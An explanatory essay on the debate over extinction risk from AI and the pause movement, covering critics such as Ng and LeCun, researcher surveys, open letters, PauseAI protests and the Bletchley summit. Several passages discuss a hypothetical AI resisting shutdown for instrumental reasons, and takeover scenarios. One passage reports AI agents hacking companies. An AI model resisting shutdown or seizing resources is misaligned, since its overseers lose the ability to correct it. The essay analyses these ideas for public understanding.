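Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known objection of the period in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it now. He thought job losses were the bigger worry. The next year he told a conference that he did not mind others forming committees on the risk so long as he was not on them, Fortune (2016) reported. By 2017 he was more critical, complaining that hype about evil AI was covering up the displacement of workers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

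Russell replied that when to start work depends on how long a solution takes as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought the comparison with Mars was poor, because nobody was moving billions of people there, while companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison was planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

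This answers Ng's point about distance. His other point, that there was nothing useful to do yet, was harder to answer in 2015. Work such as *The Off-Switch Game* suggests that researchers could at least make the problem more precise. It remained unclear whether results about such simple robots would help with real systems.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. He noted that a Roomba did not know that people existed, whereas a malevolent machine would need to understand them deeply, have intentions of its own and be able to outmanoeuvre them physically. He expected each of these to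 take far more than faster computers.

Brooks supported his scepticism with a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts had forecast no better than anyone else. MIRI answered that if nobody can predict when such AI will arrive, Brooks could not be confident that it was centuries away. It added that Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the surveyed experts did, and that he was not worried about malevolence. In a later essay, Brooks pointed out that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student with a month's teaching. AI systems have since surpassed that level, which counts against his timescale.

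He had a better objection that did not depend on dates. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set would have to understand that it was causing them problems. Russell replied that it might understand this and carry on, because avoiding those problems was no part of its goal. Russell's reply is convincing if developers write the goal as a fixed formula, but less so if a system learns its goals from human language and feedback, since it may then learn much of what people meant as well as what they said.

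The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took a different view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because both helped their primate ancestors survive and reproduce, but that the two do not always go together. Orangutans, for example, are intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. They also argued that AI systems, which did not evolve, have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

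Russell meant his coffee robot to show that no such instinct is necessary, and he made this argument to both men in a Facebook discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell called his point "a simple mathematical observation". Zador answered that it was true only of the imaginary world Russell had defined. In the real world, he argued, people might retaliate against a robot that attacked them, so attacking would rarely be its best plan. The switch calculation supports both of them. A system can have a reason to resist without any emotion, but the reason disappears if resistance is risky enough. Zador's answer is therefore most reassuring about systems that people can still defeat.

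LeCun also argued that the robot would have no further reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and that they could add new terms to its objective when something went wrong. He added that machines are physically vulnerable, and that a second machine specialising in defence could beat a rogue one with similar computing power.

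Russell replied that companies were already making the mistake that LeCun thought too stupid to make. Facebook had designed its platform to maximise clicks, and then had to change the objective because of its effects. LeCun saw the episode as a success, since the company had noticed the problem and corrected it. Facebook could do that because its software did nothing to prevent the change. The example cannot settle their disagreement, which was about whether people could correct a far more capable system in the same way.

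Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher who was moderating the discussion, suggested that Russell disagreed with LeCun and Zador mainly about how much risk to accept. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio was not sure that anyone could solve it, but thought it reasonable to expect that someone would.

### What surveyed researchers expected

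Three surveys give a rough picture of what a wider group of researchers thought before 2023. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran the first in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in 2014. They asked when machines would perform most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The researcher Katja Grace led the other two, in 2016 and 2022. Her teams set a higher bar, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

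| Survey | Who answered | Year with an even chance of such machines | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people contacted, including 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors | Median 2040; most-cited authors, 2050 | Mean 18%; most-cited authors, 8% |
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | Combined forecast 2061 | Median 5% |
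| 2022 | 738 of about 4,300 authors at the same two conferences | Combined forecast 2059 | Median 5% |

The two later surveys gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so the 5% covers other disasters too. Respondents also disagreed widely. In 2022 nearly half put the chance at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at zero. Most of the researchers contacted never replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

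Small changes in wording changed the answers a great deal. In 2016, respondents asked when machines would be able to do every human *job* gave a combined forecast more than 75 years later than those asked about every *task*. In 2022, one group gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave 10% for the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The surveys show that many researchers took the possibility seriously, but the percentages are too unstable to use as measurements of the risk.

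Both sides could use surveys of experts to support their case. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the main American AI association. Of the 80 who answered, none expected superintelligence within ten years, about two-thirds thought it was more than 25 years away, and a quarter said it would never come. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, objected in MIT Technology Review that the same poll could equally be reported as showing that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They added that a catastrophe being more than 25 years away is no reason to ignore it.

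### Research, donors and letters

Almost none of the people who accepted the extinction argument protested in the street. Most thought that the world lacked a technical solution and had years, perhaps decades, to find one, so they tried to recruit and fund researchers. MIRI argued in 2015 that knowing AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away. On that view, protests would not help, and the useful response was to start research early.

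Donors made this research possible. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and the Future of Life Institute both supported *The Off-Switch Game*. In January 2015, the institute had published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", but not for a halt to AI development. Thousands of people signed it, including many AI researchers. Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants that month.

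Advocates also needed AI researchers to take them seriously, and many of those researchers associated the subject with films. MIRI complained that Brooks and the philosopher John Searle had both mistaken Bostrom's argument for the usual story of an evil robot uprising. A march with placards about machines killing everyone would probably not have helped. The blogger Scott Alexander judged progress by who had joined the cause. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he welcomed Russell's book *Human Compatible* partly as proof that "top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about".

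Some of the people most worried about AI were also building it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, insisted on an ethics board as a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped start OpenAI in 2015, saying that they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone. People with these fears had less reason to demonstrate while they could hope to influence the companies from inside. The wider public also had little to protest against before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, since few people had used anything that resembled the systems described in the extinction argument.

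### Killer robots and a dating app

The main public campaign against a use of AI in these years concerned weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in London in April 2013 to seek a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Its supporters held demonstrations, including one at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin in March 2019. An Ipsos poll for the campaign in December 2018 found that 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed the use of such weapons, while 22% supported it.

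Russell was active in this cause too, and initiated *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched 2017 film about small armed drones. But campaigners mainly feared that armies would use these weapons as intended, with no person deciding whom to kill. Somebody could oppose the weapons without thinking that AI might ever escape human control, so the 61% is weak evidence of how many people feared extinction.

A demonstration in Texas looked much closer to a protest about AI taking over. On 14 March 2015, a group calling itself Stop the Robots gathered outside the Austin convention centre during South by Southwest, an annual festival of music, film and technology. The group numbered about two dozen, according to Reason's *Anti-Robot Protesters Take to SXSW*. They carried signs such as "Humans are the future" and chanted "I say robot, you say no-bot". The march made international headlines, and journalists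 mentioned the warnings of Musk and Hawking in their coverage, according to Global Dating Insights' *Dating App Quiver Stages Anti-Technology PR Protest at SXSW* (2015).

The anti-robot march at SXSW was an advertisement for Quiver, a dating app in which people, instead of an algorithm, suggest matches for one another. The app's makers admitted this on the protest group's website two days later, as Hays (2015) reported in *Anti-robot march at SXSW was a big PR stunt for new app*. A writer for The Next Web (2015) who was at the march heard its leader deny to reporters that it was a publicity stunt. The leader had also used a false name, including in a BBC radio interview.

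Adam Williams, an engineer at the company developing the dating app, told Gizmodo that he really did want human morality to guide technology. He said he had not expected so much attention, and that by then the app itself felt "kind of inconsequential".

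## Open letters and the first street protests, 2023

ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, two months after OpenAI released it, according to Murray (2023). In February, a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist that he loved it and should leave his wife. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next month. PauseAI (2023) noted that GPT-4 had already passed university entrance exams, a milestone that a 2020 estimate had put at 2050.

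This upset the plans of people who already accepted the extinction argument, most of whom had expected to have years or decades to solve alignment before anyone built AGI. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, the expected date of the first AGI moved from 2047 to 2026 within 18 months, as PauseAI (2023) noted when it announced a protest that autumn. The forecasters had overreacted, since by July 2026 users of the same site expected even a weak form of AGI only in August 2028. But anyone who saw the expected wait shrink from about 25 years to about three had good reason to doubt that the research would be finished in time.

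Commercial pressure was growing too. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was competing with Google and Anthropic. PauseAI argued that this competition rewarded companies for adding abilities quickly and neglecting safety.

The public was also more receptive than the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that when his friends told people outside the industry about the risk of extinction, the reply was "maybe we should not build AGI, then". This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he had spent 20 years trying to get people in the industry to take the danger seriously.

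### Three texts in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's 2015 letter had asked only for research. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

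The letter described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". It warned of propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people and a loss of control over civilisation, but did not explicitly mention extinction. It asked laboratories to use the six-month pause to agree on safety rules that outsiders could check, and governments to impose the pause if companies would not agree to one quickly. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

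Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, thought that some company heads wanted to slow down but could not defy their shareholders on their own. Although the letter was addressed to laboratories, he hoped that public pressure on the whole industry would let them all pause together.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, which he thought was "asking for too little", as Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* reported. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He thought a six-month pause was too short because making superhuman AI safe could take decades, and because people would not survive a failed first attempt and so could not learn from it.

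He also wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of graphics chips used for training, track every such chip sold and limit the computing power that anyone could use to train a system. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought other countries should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, even at the risk of war. This follows from his premises, because if one secret project could kill everyone, a ban would protect people only if every country obeyed it. But if he overestimated the danger, enforcing the ban could start an unnecessary war.

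The third text, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was a single 22-word sentence. The Statement on AI Risk said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two scientists whose work had made these systems possible.

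David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to speak about extreme risks. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign without changing what their companies did, because the statement proposed no pause, law or deadline.

The three texts asked for different things. Only the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop for a specific period. Yudkowsky alone wanted an indefinite halt backed by military force. The center asked governments and the public to rank extinction among the world's most serious risks, but did not say what anyone should do about it.

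No developer paused in response. Altman said that the March letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". Promising to wait six months might therefore have had little effect on the company's plans, but he did not do so. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. A year later the institute acknowledged that companies had instead invested heavily in the infrastructure to train even larger systems.

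The letter and the May statement had more effect on what politicians said. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Some researchers criticised both texts for distracting people from harms that AI was already causing.

### A founder, and two people in King's Cross

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur who headed a software company, had worried about AI since reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May 2023 he put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023), a Euronews report, quotes him as saying that there was "a real chance" that somebody would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months, and that he was "quite scared". By mid-June the group had nearly 300 members.

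Meindertsma was most afraid that an AI system would find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. He feared that a superintelligent system could shut down power grids or weapons if companies and governments connected AI systems to them. His timing was wrong, but his fear about hacking proved more accurate. According to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, AI agents had hacked companies by September 2026, and these incidents helped bring tens of thousands of people to the campaign.

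Meindertsma wanted one government, or the European Union (EU), to call an international summit that would agree on a pause. He did not expect companies to stop if asked, because each would fear losing ground to the others. Countries compete in the same way, so he thought a national pause would meet too much resistance. His proposal did not rely on Tegmark's hope that company heads might agree among themselves.

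PauseAI's first protests took place within days of each other. Alistair Stewart, a British volunteer, planned protests outside Google DeepMind's office in King's Cross, London, on 19 and 22 May. On the weekend between them, he planned to hand out leaflets at a London conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI.

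In its plan for the DeepMind protest, PauseAI (2023) called for a moratorium on AGI development and promised a lawful event with an "informative, inclusive and even humorous" tone. The suggested slogans included "Solve alignment first" and "We killed off the Neanderthals; will AI kill us off?" Stewart meant to hand out copies of the March letter and perhaps Yudkowsky's article, although the two texts proposed different responses.

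The protest was planned in the hope that up to 30 people would come. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI in Britain, told Foot that Stewart organised it and that he himself turned up. "There were just the two of us", he said. The Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* also describes a "two-man protest". Neither account mentions a reply from DeepMind.

On 23 May, PauseAI volunteers, five by POLITICO's count, stood outside Microsoft's Innovation Center in Brussels during an event about AI. They asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on the dangers of AI and to pause development until the world was better prepared. They also wanted Microsoft, as OpenAI's main investor, to support a pause.

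In their press release, they asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. They claimed that half of AI researchers believed superhuman AI had at least a 10% chance of ending humanity. The figure seems to come from the 2022 survey of researchers, whose question about an "extremely bad" outcome also covered disasters short of extinction. The aeroplane comparison is weaker still, because engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from many earlier flights, while nobody has built a superintelligence.

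On its *About Us* page, PauseAI calls the Brussels protest its first public action, but an earlier PauseAI list of protests begins with the DeepMind protest and also includes one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The Brussels protest, the founder's own, may have become the group's official beginning.

Over the summer the group's supporters protested outside the United Nations building in New York, in Melbourne, in the Netherlands and several times in London. Some of the London protests were about a contradiction in government policy. Sunak had set up a taskforce on AI safety with an initial £100 million, but he also said the taskforce would "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". Protesters urged him to pause the development of more dangerous systems in Britain instead, according to PauseAI (2023). They quoted the taskforce's new head, Ian Hogarth, who had recently published an article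 calling for companies to slow down.

By then the British government was organising an international summit on AI safety, which was half of what Meindertsma had asked for. His protest probably had little to do with this. The five protesters in Brussels had addressed their demand to the EU, and Sunak had meanwhile heard the same warning from the heads of the leading AI companies.

On 29 September, people protested at Meta's office in San Francisco because the company let anyone download its Llama models, including their weights, the numbers set by training. Once people have copies, a company cannot take a model back or reliably stop them from removing its safeguards. PauseAI lists a protest in the city on that date as "not officially PauseAI", but the group made a similar argument that autumn. It wanted rules to apply before training begins, because it is very hard to control the spread of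 an ability that already exists.

### Parliament Square and Bletchley Park

PauseAI held a larger, coordinated protest on 21 October, less than two weeks before the summit. An announcement on a forum for effective altruists, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, said that no draft law would prevent or even delay superintelligent AI, and blamed lobbying by AI companies. Organisers planned events in seven places in six countries.

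The London event was in Parliament Square. Beforehand, Stewart told a local reporter about fears that went well beyond extinction (Foot, 2023, *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*). He started with job losses and disinformation, then described governments using AI to watch everyone, and finally an AI takeover, in which AI "would have no reason in keeping humans". A minister, Paul Scully, responded by praising the AI Standards Hub, a new body for technical standards, but did not mention extinction or a moratorium.

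Other campaigners bought advertising. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) describes a small London billboard campaign for a pause, and a bigger campaign by another group, Control AI.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. PauseAI demanded an "immediate and indefinite pause" on the development of frontier models. This was much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to the six-month pause proposed in the March letter, although PauseAI did not call for air strikes. It asked politicians to forbid companies from building a superintelligence and to restrict the hardware needed for training. It accepted that the companies were "locked in a race" and asked them to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. Stop the AI Race later based its proposal for a conditional pause on a similar request.

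Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit for Sunak, had already rejected the main demand, saying that pausing AI development "now would be premature". He also did not expect the meeting to produce "hard controls". Protesters outside on the first day therefore had little chance of changing the outcome.

They could not get near the delegates either. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, describes heavy rain, high metal fences and tens of police officers on foot, bicycles and horses. She does not say how many protesters there were, but she reports that their placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One of them, Kabir Kumar, told her that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to reach adulthood. He expected a system smarter than people to "take all the resources humans need to survive", or perhaps to cause a nuclear winter to cool its servers. The detail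 about cooling servers is his own, but the rest follows the extinction argument.

The governments at the summit agreed with the protesters about more than Clifford's remarks suggested. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and named problems of control and alignment among the causes. This agreement was striking for a movement that had started with two people on a pavement less than six months earlier, though the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and the company heads explain it better than the protests do.

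The two sides differed on what to do. The Declaration committed its signatories to studying the risks together and making their own policies, and said that developers had a special responsibility for safety. It did not use the word "extinction", limit training, prohibit anything or give anyone the power to inspect laboratories. KQED later summarised it as a promise of transparency and human oversight.

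Meindertsma called the Declaration a small first step and said the world needed "binding international treaties". He cited as models the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which made countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a 1995 protocol that banned laser weapons designed to blind people.

Both treaties show that governments can agree to give up a technology, but neither is a close match for AI. The chemical industry could replace the harmful substances with others that did much the same job, but a company told not to build a superintelligence has no obvious substitute for the profits it hopes to make. The ban on blinding lasers is a closer match in one way, because governments agreed to it before any army had used such weapons widely. But armies lost little by doing without them, whereas many governments expect advanced AI to bring wealth and military strength.

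*Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, was more positive about the summit, arguing that "for all the carping" it had moved the world forward on AI safety. This is compatible with Meindertsma's verdict, since countries can make progress towards cooperation without getting any closer to a pause.

### Rag-tag protesters and serious warnings

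POLITICO mocked the small turnout in Brussels under the headline "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels". The article's web address still contains the joke that anti-AI protesters, "well five of them", had descended on the city. POLITICO was right that few people came, but the turnout is not evidence about the danger they were protesting against.

Reporters sometimes made jokes about films even when they took the protesters seriously. The introduction to Rowley's article said that only the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film, could have got past the fences at Bletchley, but she let Kumar explain himself at length. John Angus, a passer-by in the town, brought up the film seriously. "I reckon AI is going to take over," he told her. "Remember The Terminator?" He was mainly worried about the town's lack of work.

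Khatsenkova's report for Euronews treated PauseAI as a political campaign. She explained why its members thought an AI system might resist being shut down and why Meindertsma wanted international action. She also gave the opposing view that AI was too undeveloped to threaten humanity and that biased or incorrect answers mattered more. WIRED's headline, "Meet the AI Protest Group Campaigning Against Human Extinction", described the group's aim seriously. TIME published an argument for a pause by Meindertsma and a co-author.

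The May statement drew some mockery despite its famous signatories. The Next Web's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023) listed the technology executives who had signed it, then added "and, err, the musician Grimes". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, mocked the statement as technology leaders overpromising what their product could do. That criticism hardly applied to the protesters, who had no AI product to sell.

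Yudkowsky received the harshest treatment. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical machine more than the war his policy might cause. The headline made him sound enthusiastic about war, but it had a basis in his statement that countries should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of somebody breaking the moratorium.

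## How AI researchers judged the extinction claim, 2023–2026

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Katja Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey of AI researchers on a much larger scale. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. A majority put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more.

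*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers to four differently worded questions. Nearly everyone answered the question about long-run outcomes, and the survey randomly selected which of the other three each person saw.

| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
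| Future AI advances causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome from future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace's team surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that the team analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%.

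The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so researchers' views seem to have changed less than the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. Across the three extinction questions, the share who said 10% or more was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in the later survey.

### What the wording changes

Researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This probability depends heavily on the question asked. As in 2022, respondents gave higher probabilities when the question named loss of human control as the cause, possibly because a catastrophe is easier to imagine with an explanation of how it would happen.

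The questions still covered more than extinction. Grace concedes in an *FAQ* published by AI Impacts, the research organisation where she works, that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead, since many respondents may have had other disasters in mind.

Estimates for extinction alone have been lower. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked smaller groups how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

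Estimates also depend on the examples and answer format that respondents are given. Karger's team showed some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to reply in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace answers that nobody has repeated this result, and that somebody with a tiny number in mind would be unlikely to write 5%. Her second point is fair for people who already had a number in mind, but many respondents may have had none until she asked.

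Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of its questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would come to outperform people at everything. Answers of 10% or above were slightly more common on the three extinction questions, which did not include that assumption, than on the question about long-run outcomes, which did.

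The headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) overstates the result of a University College London survey that let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. Someone who would put the risk of extinction at 10% when asked may still mention misinformation first when unprompted. In Grace's survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other danger listed.

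### Who replied

Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 responded, and only 10% responded to the later survey. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

Grace's team took precautions against this. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The team also paid respondents, and about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. In the strongest check, the median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, so a committed minority cannot have produced that figure.

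It is still unclear how the other 85% would have answered. Some, like Dietterich, were sceptics, whose absence would make the survey's estimates too high. Other gaps in the sample may make them too low. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates when they did. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues.

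Self-selection can make a large difference to survey answers. Before a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, organisers asked the audience a version of Grace's general question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, whereas Grace's team wrote to everyone on a list.

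Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk?* (2025). They fell roughly into one group that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas like this one.

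Field's survey shows that many experts who dismissed the extinction argument had probably never studied one of its main steps. It does not show whether reading more would change their minds, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

### Russian roulette

Protesters have good reason to cite such surveys, which show that the fear extends well beyond activists, but the figures they quote are sometimes too high. For example, when PauseAI announced the February 2026 march in London, it quoted Stuart Russell as saying that if companies succeed in building a superintelligence, "most experts" put the chance of human extinction "somewhere between 10 and 50 percent". He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet.

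A six-chambered revolver has about a 17% chance of firing with one bullet and a 50% chance with three. The survey medians of 5% and 10% are equivalent to one bullet in 20 chambers and one in ten. The means of 16.2% and 18.3% are close to one in six only because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

The words "most experts" are harder to defend, because neither survey shows a clear majority of respondents between 10% and 50%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the question. In the later survey, published seven months after the march, 51% did. All of these shares include people who answered above 50%.

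Russell's claim was about what would happen if companies built a superintelligence, but the survey questions did not include that condition. Suppose a researcher thinks that only a superintelligence could kill everyone, and that there is a 50% chance of anyone ever building one. If she puts the overall risk of extinction at 5%, she must put it at 10% if a superintelligence is built. So Russell may be right about what experts think, but these surveys do not establish it. PauseAI printed his statement without mentioning this difference.

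In the same announcement, PauseAI's Joseph Miller said there was a "scientific consensus" that superintelligent systems could have catastrophic consequences. Field's 78% figure gives him some support if "could" means only that the possibility deserves attention, but there is no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. In Brussels in 2023, PauseAI claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI ending humanity. That claim has since become more accurate, if permanent disempowerment counts as ending humanity.

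Academics make mistakes with these numbers too. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) attribute findings from two surveys of different people to the same respondents. They write that over a third of the researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the odds of a species-ending catastrophe at 10% or higher. Elsewhere in the article, they more carefully say that most of those who warn about extinction consider it too uncertain to dismiss but do not call it highly probable.

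The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody should base policy on such numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but forecasters of extinction by AI have neither past cases nor an established theory. Grace accepts that her respondents' guesses are unreliable. But she argues that any policy, including leaving companies alone, rests on a guess about the future, and that her results at least disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

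### Whether the fear distracts from present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers answered the March 2023 pause letter within days. They had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models. They criticized the letter for focusing on hypothetical future minds and ignoring what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. In an editorial that June, *Nature*'s editors also urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

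This objection assumes that talk of extinction attracts investment, gives technology executives more influence over policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, asked whether each effect had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms.

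They found little support for most of the objection. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the objection predicts. They also cited evidence that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while warnings about extinction spread. They conceded that there are some real conflicts. For example, removing biased material from training data may help people now but do almost nothing to prevent a loss of control.

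Trends alone cannot show whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, because interest in those harms might have grown even faster without it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments that tested this more directly, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate social effects or its benefits. Everyone then rated how worried they were about various dangers.

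Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

These experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about discrimination or fake news. They cannot show what happens after years of such coverage, because participants saw a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. They also measured worry, which people can feel about several dangers at once, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited staff. Critics such as Gebru were mainly concerned with the choices of politicians, journalists and funders, which the experiments did not test.

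Even if the warnings crowded out other subjects, that would not reduce the danger. Gebru and her co-authors gave a reason to pay attention to something else, and a person could accept it and still believe that AI might kill everyone.

### Whether companies benefit from the fear

Some critics think the warnings help the companies that repeat them, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful to investors. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that companies also use the warnings to look responsible while avoiding questions about the harm they do now.

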